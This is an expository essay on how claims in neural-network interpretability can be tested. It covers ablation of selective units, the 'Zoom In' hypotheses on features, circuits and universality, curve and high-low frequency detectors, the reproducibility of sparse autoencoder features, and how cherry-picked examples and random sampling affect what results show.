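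On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of film-review sentences, the classifier scored 91.76% with every neuron, 91.87% without the sentiment neuron, and 88.52% with only the sentiment neuron. On three other datasets, deleting the neuron lowered the score by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen neurons each, and most of them did better than the sentiment neuron alone.

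These results refute the idea that the model stores all or most of its information about sentiment in one neuron. They don't show that the original classifier ignored the neuron, because Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the classifier after each deletion, which let it learn to use other neurons instead. Radford and colleagues' narrower claim, that the neuron predicts sentiment, holds up very well, since the neuron alone does almost as well as a hundred chosen at random.

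### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit in place. If several units do the same job, removing one of them may change nothing even though the job is essential. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by changing how networks train. Training normally minimises a measure of classification error, to which they added a term for selectivity:

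$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \cdot \overline{SI}$$

where $\overline{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the units. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it.

They predicted that the penalty would lower accuracy if networks need class-selective units, raise it if such units hinder them, and leave it unchanged if selectivity is irrelevant. They trained 20 networks from different random starts for each setting.

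In ResNet18, an 18-layer network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60% as average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in an ordinary network, and the penalty did increasing harm only below about 0.10. A 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 lost about 2% of its accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity was much worse. Even the smallest reward reduced ResNet18's accuracy, and a large one lowered it to about 25%.

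The penalty might have shifted selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, but hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers. Those layers may therefore have kept class information in combinations of units, which the penalty didn't directly target.

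This is good evidence that image classifiers can work without much class selectivity in single units. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, which are trained without a selectivity penalty and may still rely on selective units, even if they could have learned to work without them.

Later work has not settled the question. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that ablating class-selective neurons does more damage early in training than later, and that suppressing selectivity early on impairs learning. Selective units might therefore help a network learn but matter less once it is trained.

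Dipani and Ratan Murty also tested whether category-selective units are necessary and sufficient for predicting responses in the human brain from a network's activations. Removing these units barely affected the predictions, while predictions from these units alone were substantially worse. Hu and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for the task. But the experiment measured predictions of brain responses, so it provides little evidence about whether the networks need these units to classify images.

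### When a prediction fails

A failed prediction doesn't necessarily refute the hypothesis behind it. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early twentieth century, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it to knowledge in general. It is now known as the Duhem–Quine problem. A hypothesis $H$ produces a prediction $O$ only with the help of auxiliary assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ about such things as the instruments and the data:

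$$(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow O$$

If $O$ is false, at least one item on the left must be false, but we can't tell which from logic alone. So researchers can blame the method, the dataset or the metric and keep the hypothesis.

Zhou and colleagues did this when they responded to Morcos and colleagues. They ran much the same ablations on AlexNet and confirmed that removing class-selective units did little damage to overall accuracy. They attributed this to the metric, because with 365 kinds of place, a 23-point fall on one of them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. As with the bed unit, the damage showed up when they looked at each class separately. Removing a unit sensitive to waterfalls cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. Removing more selective units also tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class.

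Changing the metric after a disappointing result should make readers suspicious, particularly as the worst of 365 classes will show some loss for almost any unit. But Zhou and colleagues also compared single units with random directions, and found that removing a unit did more concentrated damage than removing a random direction. They then tested a new prediction that, if selective units specialise, a unit's selectivity should reveal which class will suffer most from its removal. A simple classifier trained on three networks identified that class correctly for 38% of the units in two others, whereas random guessing would succeed about 0.3% of the time. Popper accepted changes to auxiliary assumptions only if they left a theory no harder to refute. By that standard, changing the metric was a reasonable way to defend the hypothesis, although the classifier was still wrong for most units.

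When an ablation experiment doesn't show the predicted effect, many assumptions other than the hypothesis could be wrong. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average activation did more damage than setting it to zero, so the size of the effect depends partly on how the unit is removed. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers ablate attention heads, the components that move information between words in a language model, later components partly compensate. A small effect may then reflect this compensation.

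Removing many units at once to deal with redundancy creates other problems. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) reports an experiment that removed neurons across two layers of a digit classifier, starting with the least selective. This mostly removed general features in the first layer, which the selective neurons in the second layer needed. The paper concludes that removing neurons from several layers together cannot show whether selectivity matters.

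Test results also depend on how researchers read a network's activations. Donnelly and Roegiest followed Radford and colleagues in using the model's state after the last word of a review. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Stanford collection, accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. With activations averaged over the whole sentence, it stayed at about 89%. A researcher who used only the final state might have attributed the drop to the neurons rather than to the way they were measured.

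Researchers can't test every assumption, but they can check the most doubtful ones separately before they test the hypothesis. For example, they could first check whether an accuracy measure changes when they remove a unit already known to matter. If it does and the main prediction then fails, a faulty measure is a less likely explanation.

### Fixing the test in advance

Exploratory work generates a hypothesis, and confirmatory work fixes a hypothesis in advance and then tests it on new data. Both are valuable, but an exploratory result can't count as its own confirmation. If someone searches 1,000 units for the one that best separates dogs from cats, that unit's score is probably partly due to luck and will tend to drop on new pictures.

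Dipani and Ratan Murty used separate data to form and test their hypotheses. They looked for differences between networks and brains using one network and one person's brain scans, then tested the resulting hypotheses on seven other people, 350 new images and ten other networks. The tests supported the hypothesis that face-selective units exaggerate the difference between human and animal faces. They also reported that the tests gave little support to a similar hypothesis about human and animal bodies.

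Preregistration makes this separation visible to others. Researchers publish or deposit a dated plan that states the hypothesis, the data, the analysis and the result that would count as failure, and only then run the test. This limits what psychologists call researcher degrees of freedom, the choices about which data to exclude or which conditions to compare that can turn a null result into a finding. Preregistration protects less against this in research on neural networks than in clinical trials, because the network usually exists already and a test may take only minutes, so a researcher could secretly run it before writing the plan. Testing on networks trained after the plan's date would help.

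McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, shows both what fixed thresholds can do and how they can lose their force. McCann studied a tiny language-model-style network, with about 104,000 weights, that tracks whether brackets in a sequence match. Before the analysis, McCann set four thresholds for a successful explanation:

- The network's output probabilities must differ from the correct algorithm's by less than 0.0001 on a standard measure.
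- Its weights must match a written specification, with a mean squared error below 0.001.
- Predictions of what happens when a component's activation is replaced by its average must correlate with the measurements above 0.99.
- Predictions of the damage from ablating a component must also correlate with the measurements above 0.99.

The network's result was 1.74 times the output threshold, and McCann reports it as a failure. If the threshold had not been fixed in advance, it would have been tempting to call such a small discrepancy a success.

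The other three tests passed, but only because changes to the plan had made them nearly impossible to fail. McCann had intended to predict the effects of interventions with a quick estimate based on gradients. In five networks, the correlation between its predictions and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. McCann reasonably blamed the estimate, since gradients are small and noisy by the end of training. But the replacement method is mathematically equal to the effect it is supposed to predict, apart from rounding, so a correlation above 0.9995 was guaranteed. McCann also replaced a hand-written specification with a tidied copy of the trained network's own weights, so the specification matched the network perfectly.

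McCann discloses all this and warns readers not to treat those passes as evidence, yet counts only one deviation from the original plan, a change in how training penalised large weights. When McCann applied the intervention tests across separately trained networks, where they could fail, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69. A threshold only constrains a researcher if the plan also specifies what to measure and what to compare it with.

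### Rating whole families of methods

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models if its claims met three standards. Claims should be falsifiable. They should be reproducible, so that repeated analyses find the same mechanism and small changes don't overturn it. They should also be predictive, which means saying what a model will do in conditions nobody has yet tested. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods:

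| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Lee and colleagues make their most detailed case about sparse autoencoders. They cite evidence that amplifying a feature works on some inputs and fails on others, and that the features depend on the training data. In one example, a feature associated with refusing requests in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text. This evidence supports the "no" for reproducibility. But they also treat such failures as a sign that the claims aren't falsifiable, which confuses a refuted claim with an unfalsifiable one. If a researcher says that a feature controls refusal and it fails to do so on web text, the test has refuted the claim, so the claim was falsifiable.

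A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and then computes its answer from them. An expert can correct a concept and see whether the answer improves, which justifies the "yes" for falsifiability. The "maybe" for reproducibility is fair because the concepts often don't transfer to other tasks. The "no" for prediction is harder to understand, since the model shows directly how its answer would change if a concept were different.

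Lee and colleagues say very little about attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier word. They rely on Leavitt and Morcos, whose case studies were about saliency maps and single units. They give no argument for their ratings of probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a property from a network's activations. Their "maybe" for prediction seems right, because a probe can find information that the network never uses, but their "yes" for reproducibility needs evidence.

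It is also doubtful that a method can be falsifiable, as opposed to a claim made with it. "This attention head always attends to the previous word" is a claim about attention, and a single sentence in which the head attends elsewhere could refute it. With the same sparse autoencoder, a researcher could make a claim close to Leavitt and Morcos's very weak hypothesis, such as "this feature represents honesty", or one close to their strong hypothesis, such as "doubling this feature will halve the number of false answers on these 500 questions".

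## How have the 2020 claims about features, circuits and universality held up?

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks:

1. Features are their fundamental unit, and each feature corresponds to a direction.
2. Weights connect features into circuits.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

"Zoom In" also claims that features and circuits can be rigorously studied and understood. It calls its claims speculative but, citing Schwann's claims about cells, considers them worth stating even if one proved false. The claims are also meant partly as advice on how to study networks, which complicates testing because advice can't be false, even when it is unhelpful.

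"Fundamental unit" is nearly as vague as the "foundation" in Leavitt and Morcos's very weak hypothesis. A claim that a particular circuit works in a particular way is much easier to test. Universality is also testable, since anyone can train a second network and examine its features and circuits.

### Ten curve detectors

The strongest evidence for the first two claims comes from ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these units detect curves, and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reported many of the experiments in detail. *Curve Detectors* divided "this unit detects curves" into four narrower claims. Causality means that curves themselves activate the unit, rather than something that often accompanies curves. Generality means that curves of many sizes, colours and textures activate it. Purity means that it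 has no important second function. The family claim is that the ten units together cover every orientation.

Feature visualization would have been evidence against the claim that curves cause the unit to activate if it had produced something other than curves. Every optimized image contained curves, even when the procedure also rewarded images for differing from one another, which should have revealed any other stimulus that activates the unit equally strongly. The images also contained short lines perpendicular to the curve. *Curve Detectors* lists several possible explanations, such as the spokes of wheels and the markings on clocks, but does not settle on one.

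Optimized images show only what produces extreme activations, so the researchers also looked at photographs, concentrating on one unit, 3b:379. Many of the photographs that activate it most show clocks, and someone who saw only those might call it a clock detector. Cammarata therefore labelled over 800 photographs, sampled from all levels of activation, without seeing the activations. The labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve", which meant a curve more than 45 degrees from the expected orientation. If the labels had been unrelated to the activations, the claim that the unit detects curves would have failed. The labels separated cleanly by activation, and almost all the strong activations came from photographs of curves.

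The weak activations are harder to interpret. The unit is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most images that count as curves produce a weak activation or none. The researchers did not calculate what share of all curves the unit detects, because labelling errors would dominate the result. Instead, they weighted each activation by its size, so one activation of 100 counts as much as a hundred activations of 1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output.

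The other 45% came from images that Cammarata had labelled as having no curve or an opposing one. The article attributes this to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. The researchers visualized which units in the layer below were responsible and found subtle curves in many of the disputed images. They suggest that 3b:379 is better than a person at spotting such curves. They may be right, since Cammarata had started seeing afterimages from looking at so many curves. But they used the network to correct labels that were supposed to test it. Their explanation would be more convincing if new people found the same curves without seeing the visualizations.

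Drawn curves avoid the problem of clocks, because the picture contains nothing but a curve. A weak response to them would have counted against causality, and a strong response to straight lines or corners would have counted against purity. The best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The corners that activated the units most were those that most resembled a curve of the right orientation, and activation rose steadily as the researchers rounded the corners off. Straight edges in a narrow range of orientations also produced a partial response. Colour made little difference. Barely visible changes in orientation or radius, however, could change the activation by several standard deviations, and the article calls the units fragile.

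As a photograph was rotated, the units activated one after another. The family claim would have failed if the same unit had stayed active throughout. However, tests with drawn curves revealed two large gaps, and some smaller ones, in the orientations that the ten units cover. *Zoom In* had said that the units span the full range, so this part of the claim was wrong as stated. According to *Curve Detectors*, the gaps exist partly because other units, which respond to curves in two different orientations, help to fill them.

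The remaining arguments concern the circuit. Each curve detector receives input from smaller curve detectors in the layer below, through a five-by-five grid of weights. If it detects a long curve, it should have positive weights along the curve's path from small detectors that match its direction at each point, and negative weights from small detectors with the opposite orientation. Large weights from fur or colour detectors would have suggested another function. Olah and colleagues found the expected pattern, and it rotates from one unit to the next along with the preferred curve. They also found many smaller weights that they couldn't explain.

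The researchers then looked at which units in the next layer use the curve detectors. These units respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, as one would expect. This is probably the weakest of the seven arguments. It depends on the researchers having labelled those units correctly, and among so many units some were bound to involve curves.

Setting the weights by hand is a much harder test to pass by luck, because a wrong account of the algorithm would probably produce units that don't work. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared their hand-made units with the natural ones on drawn curves and found similar activations across a range of radii and orientations. However, the comparison provides little evidence about purity, because two units could agree on every drawn curve while one of them also responded to something else in photographs.

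The evidence for causality and generality is strong, but Olah and colleagues concede that purity is still uncertain. A label can fit a unit's responses to drawn curves and still mislead. For example, unit 4a:406 in the next layer looked like a detector of upward-facing curves with unexplained responses at two other angles, until photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

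Ten units are too few to establish a claim about all features, and even these took the researchers months to understand instead of the week they had expected.

### From units to directions

Polysemantic units are the main difficulty for the first claim. Olah and colleagues traced one case through the weights of InceptionV1, where one layer has a unit that detects cars and the next layer spreads this information over several units that mainly detect dogs. Polysemantic units also make circuits harder to read. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads and neurons in brains are also polysemantic.

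Olah and colleagues defined features as directions from the start, and said that some directions would be combinations of units. The first claim would be false for a great many units if a feature had to be a single unit, but researchers who turned from units to directions were following the original definition, not changing it to rescue the claim. Still, this definition makes the claim harder to refute. Researchers can check every unit in a layer of 512, but the layer has infinitely many directions, so a failed search never proves that the right direction doesn't exist. To make the claim testable again, researchers needed a procedure for finding directions and a prediction about what it would find.

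The gaps in orientation among InceptionV1's known curve detectors offered such a test, because they were documented before anyone applied a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the network. If the network stores features in superposition, the missing curve detectors might exist as combinations of units. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the network's early layers and measured how the SAE features responded to drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to orientations in the gaps.

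Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. If superposition explains this, an SAE should split the unit into two features with one orientation each. The SAE found two such features, but also a third that responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on active features. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell and the single-curve features' maximum activations rose.

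This supports the revised claim, but not very strongly. Gorton changed the penalty after seeing an awkward result, and the theory doesn't specify which penalty is correct. Adding and subtracting nearby units might also produce a direction for a missing orientation whether or not the rest of the network uses that direction as a feature. Researchers could check whether later layers use the new directions as they use the known curve units. Gorton describes the results as examples and does not claim to defend them systematically.

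Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggests that polysemantic units may instead be largely a side effect of older architectures. If so, better architectures would remove the problem that researchers solved by studying directions instead of individual units.

### Similar features in other networks

Olah and colleagues described their own evidence for universality as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and one other family of units in several image classifiers. To show more, they said, researchers would have to establish what the feature is in each network and then show that the same weights produce it. Correlated activations between units in two networks aren't enough, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would be correlated too.

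The other family, high-low frequency detectors, comes closest to meeting this standard. These are 15 units in mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b, that respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and smooth areas on the other. Photographs that activate them typically show a sharp object, such as a hummingbird with tiny head feathers, against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports tests like those for curves. The researchers drew patterns, rotated them, and varied the difference in detail between the two sides. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered all orientations.

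The weights showed that each high-low detector combines general detectors of fine detail on one side with general detectors of smoothness on the other, ruling out the hypothesis that it combines units from the layer below that already respond to a contrast in a particular direction. The same two groups of lower units supplied every high-low detector.

Similar units exist in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network, though AlexNet has so few layers that a match in depth can't be very precise. The researchers also found the same two components, fine detail and smoothness, in the weights of three other networks. This is more impressive because it is evidence that a circuit recurs, and not just a feature. However, these are networks in which the search succeeded, and to estimate how common the detectors are, we would also need to know where it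 failed. The networks all learned from photographs, in which sharp objects against blurred backgrounds are common.

Olah and colleagues also said that discovering a feature unknown in biology in an artificial network, and then finding it in a brain, would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) described something similar in mice in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs from ImageNet, recorded thousands of neurons, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. They then used the network to generate 20 images for each neuron that differed from one another as much as possible, but each had a predicted response of at least 85% of the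 maximum. The next day they showed the images to the same neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the images produced on average 75% of the response to the neuron's single best image.

Many of the neurons had a field of view with two parts, one where they kept responding when a texture shifted position and one where they responded only to a fixed pattern. They tended to prefer finer detail in the first part. Ding and colleagues suggest that such neurons help to detect the boundaries of objects. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* had also concluded that its units were mainly used to detect object boundaries.

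This is encouraging, but it is not quite the result Olah and colleagues had in mind. Ding and colleagues define their neurons mainly by their tolerance of shifts, not by a contrast in detail. They were surveying neurons in general, so they had not specified a test of the 2020 prediction in advance. The two lines of research were also not entirely separate, since Sophia Sanborn, one of Ding's many co-authors, had advised Olah and colleagues on links to neuroscience. Researchers could now test the prediction directly by showing mice the drawn patterns that activate InceptionV1's detectors.

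### Neurons in language models

Universality looks much weaker for single neurons in language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of the same model that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a network's random starting weights. They kept the models this similar so that matching neurons would be as likely as possible. They ran 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) through all five models and recorded every neuron's activations.

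For each neuron in one model, they looked for the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most. Some correlation will arise just from searching so many neurons, so they subtracted the best correlation with a random mixture of neurons:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ in model $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation with a random mixture. If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 and the mixtures average 0.2, it scores 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5, a threshold they admit has no principled basis.

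Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in the medium-sized GPT-2 passed the test for universality, and about 4% did in the small GPT-2. Most of the universal neurons had a clear interpretation. For example, one was active when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical texts. The later study *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that such neurons appear early in training, that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages, and that ablating them makes the model's predictions significantly worse.

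A researcher who picks an interesting neuron in one GPT-2 model therefore shouldn't expect to find its counterpart in another, even one with the same architecture and training data. But Gurnee and colleagues tested only whether single neurons recur. Two networks could represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons, and nearly all of those neurons would fail this test. The result is compatible with the third claim, universality, if features are directions in activation space.

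Larger structures may recur more reliably. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps the internal structure of small language models during training and reports that the maps look very similar across four seeds. One part of the structure developed differently in two of the seeds, and the researchers examined the first seed more closely than the other three.

### The same network, decomposed twice

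If features are directions, researchers need a reliable way to find them before they can compare networks. The simplest check is to train two SAEs on the same network and see whether they find the same features. This tests the method rather than universality, but if the features found in one network vary between training runs, a difference between two networks is hard to interpret.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each SAE had about 33,000 features, and the two were trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random seed. An algorithm paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the overall similarity of the pairs. A pair counted as shared if the two features' encoder directions had a cosine similarity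 of at least 0.7, meaning an angle of at most about 45 degrees, and their decoder directions did too.

Only 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for the small model, about 35% of the features in any one SAE had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features still had clear interpretations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest counterpart in the second SAE responded to something unrelated. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a network's activations, rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

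Whether an SAE learns the same features when retrained depends heavily on the size of its dictionary. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE with only 15 features to sort the steps in a model's reasoning, and on average 14 of the 15 matched when the researchers retrained it with a new seed.

A much larger experiment helps explain the instability. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in 5% or fewer. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used a different model, a larger dictionary and a stricter definition of a match.

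Removing unstable features harmed the network's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as punctuation or fragments of words. More training reduced their number only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

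Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same thing. Two SAEs might find the same subspace (a flat region of the activation space with fewer dimensions) but divide it into different directions. To test whether this could happen, they made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

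In GPT-2 itself, the subspace spanned by one SAE's unstable features also describes the unstable features in the other SAEs well. But by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features occupy about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. This similarity between SAEs is less surprising when the subspace is so large. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises in this way.

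Researchers can also increase stability by choosing a different kind of SAE. In the same experiment, an older type that penalizes activations instead of fixing how many features may be active had almost no unstable features, but it reproduced the network's activations less accurately. A feature may therefore be stable because of the method used to find it, so stability alone doesn't show that the feature is real.

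### Predictions from a theory of features

The most direct attempt to make the first claim refutable came in October 2026. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, began with the assumption that a language model's representation of a text $x$ is a combination of a few features from a very long list:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

The columns of $A$ are the features' directions, and $z(x)$ gives the strength of each feature, which is zero for nearly all features in any one text. They proved that if the texts are varied enough, no other equally economical list of features describes the representations exactly. Any shorter list would need at least twice as many features for some texts. Suppose someone coined the word "sidewalktree" because trees and sidewalks usually appear together. It would save a word when both were present, but describing a tree in a field would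 take a second word to cancel the sidewalk.

They also proved that, under further assumptions, an SAE too small to hold every feature should still recover the most common ones. They derived predictions from this that contradicted what many researchers believed about SAEs. Many features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. Two SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both texts. A general feature that splits into specific ones as the SAE grows should return when the SAE grows further.

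Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most, the figure was usually close to zero and never above 15%. Some general features, such as one for text beginning with the letter "a", disappeared and came back. This effect vanished when the smaller SAEs could use as many features at once as the largest ones, so it may be due mainly to the limit on how many features they could use.

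These predictions could have failed, which is a clear improvement on "features are the fundamental unit", but they are still fairly loose. The theory predicts that many features should persist but not how many, so if 40% had persisted, it would have been hard to call that a refutation. The researcher must also choose a suitable number of active features, and could blame that choice if a prediction failed.

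Several of these findings suggest that common features are more reproducible. Peng and colleagues found that more common features were more likely to persist, and the unstable features in GPT-2 were active less than half as often as the stable ones. This is a problem for using SAEs to check a model for rare but dangerous behaviour, since the relevant features may be the least likely to reappear. For the same reason, failing to find a feature in one SAE is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

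Hu and colleagues recommend looking for whatever stays the same when the seed changes, even if it is larger than a feature. They cite studies of language models in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same during training while the components that implemented it changed. If this is typical, a description of the algorithm in one network should carry over to another more often than a list of the units or features involved.

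## How does the choice of examples change what they show?

In a review of neural networks as models of vision, the neuroscientist Kriegeskorte (2015) showed images of the patterns that activate 20 units in an image classifier, four from each of five layers. These patterns grow more complex from layer to layer, broadly as they do in the brain. Kriegeskorte warned that these units were chosen because they confirmed a bias towards interpretable units, and that units like them "may be the exception rather than the rule". Such a figure can mislead readers about the rest of the network even if every image in it is accurate.

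### Where selection happens

Researchers make at least seven choices before a set of examples reaches the reader:

| Choice | How it can make a claim look stronger |
|---|---|
| Model | Researchers often study networks known for clear units, which may be unusual in that respect. |
| Layer | Clear units may be common in one layer and rare in the others. |
| Unit | The clearest of several hundred units need not resemble the rest. |
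| Dataset | If a dataset contains no cars, a unit that responds to dogs and cars will look like a dog detector. |
| Part of the activation range | The highest activations may all come from one kind of input and the weaker ones from another. |
| Optimization settings | A stronger regularizer can make a feature visualization look more natural, whatever the unit responds to. |
| Runs | Researchers tend to repeat a run that produced a muddle and to stop after one that produced a clear image. |

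Researchers usually have a good reason for each choice and need not intend to deceive anyone. For example, a researcher who wants to understand a circuit will start in a layer where some units make sense. The choice of dataset is easy to overlook because researchers often use the standard one, yet units in the language model BERT have seemed to respond to different concepts in different datasets.

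The choices also multiply, so three options at each of the seven points give 2,187 ways to arrive at a figure. Someone can try a few dozen and keep the clearest without falsifying any data. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, started each visualization from an average of 15 photographs because that worked better than using 1, 50, 100 or 200. This is a sensible way to develop a method, and they report it openly, but they don't show the other results, so readers see only how the method performs at its best setting.

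Selection can also distort numerical results. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that when researchers scan many components and report the best one, the usual confidence interval for that component is too optimistic. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of components tested. For 1,000 components, a 5% error rate becomes 0.005% per component. The paper recommends reporting results with and without the correction to show how much difference selection makes. But the correction works only if researchers count everything they tried, including discarded runs.

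### Nine dogs and a thousand cars

In an invented example, a dataset has 10,000 images, of which 100 show dogs and 1,000 show cars. A unit's activation is between 8 and 10 for dogs, between 5 and 7 for cars, and zero for everything else, so its top 100 images all show dogs. But if dogs average 9 and cars average 6, dogs contribute 900 to the unit's total activation and cars contribute 6,000, or 87% of the total. Feature visualization could easily miss the cars too, because it optimizes an image to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

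Strong activations may affect the network's output more than weak ones do. If no unit in the next layer responded to activations below 7, the activations from the cars would have no effect. To find out whether weaker activations matter, researchers have to measure their effect on the network's output.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, did this for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. They set one channel at a time to zero and measured how much the network's performance changed on each ImageNet validation image. They then calculated how much of the total change came from the images that activated the channel most:

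| Images with the highest activations | Average share of a channel's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The 15 images that activate the channel most strongly each matter nearly nine times as much as an average image, but there are too few of them to account for much of what the channel does. The top 10% of images account for 39% of the effect in the last group of layers but only 12% in the first layer. If every image mattered equally, they would account for 10%. These figures may somewhat understate the importance of strong activations, because the calculation counts helpful and harmful changes alike, and small, haphazard changes on thousands of images add up.

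Oikarinen and Weng also found a real unit much like the invented one. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. A researcher who saw only its top 15 images would probably call it a snow detector.

### Ten units out of a thousand

A similar problem arises with the choice of units. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers pick ten units from a layer of 1,000 for their clarity and show them in a paper's figure. The figure would look the same whether only those ten units were clear or all 1,000 were, so the share of clear units in the layer could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. Showing 50 hand-picked units would only raise the minimum to 5%.

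Now suppose the researchers draw 30 units at random and find that 24 are clear. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range for the share of clear units in the whole layer:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share in the sample (0.8), $n$ is the sample size (30), and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 63% to 90%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true share in roughly 95% of samples. The random sample is much better evidence than ten perfect units that most of the layer is clear, even though it includes six failures. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many units.

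Random sampling is informative even when it turns up no counterexamples. If a fraction $p$ of all inputs are counterexamples to a claim, the chance of missing them in $n$ random draws is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding none:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If n random inputs contain no counterexample, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of counterexamples is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 100 such inputs, the rate is probably below about 3%. In a dataset of 50,000 images, a 3% rate would still mean 1,500 counterexamples. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 random inputs with no counterexample.

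Researchers also have to sample from inputs that can test the claim. Suppose the claim is that a picture contains a dog whenever a certain unit is active. If the unit is active for one image in 1,000, a random sample of 100 images will contain no active case about 90% of the time, and so can't test the claim. Researchers should instead draw the 100 images from those that activate the unit.

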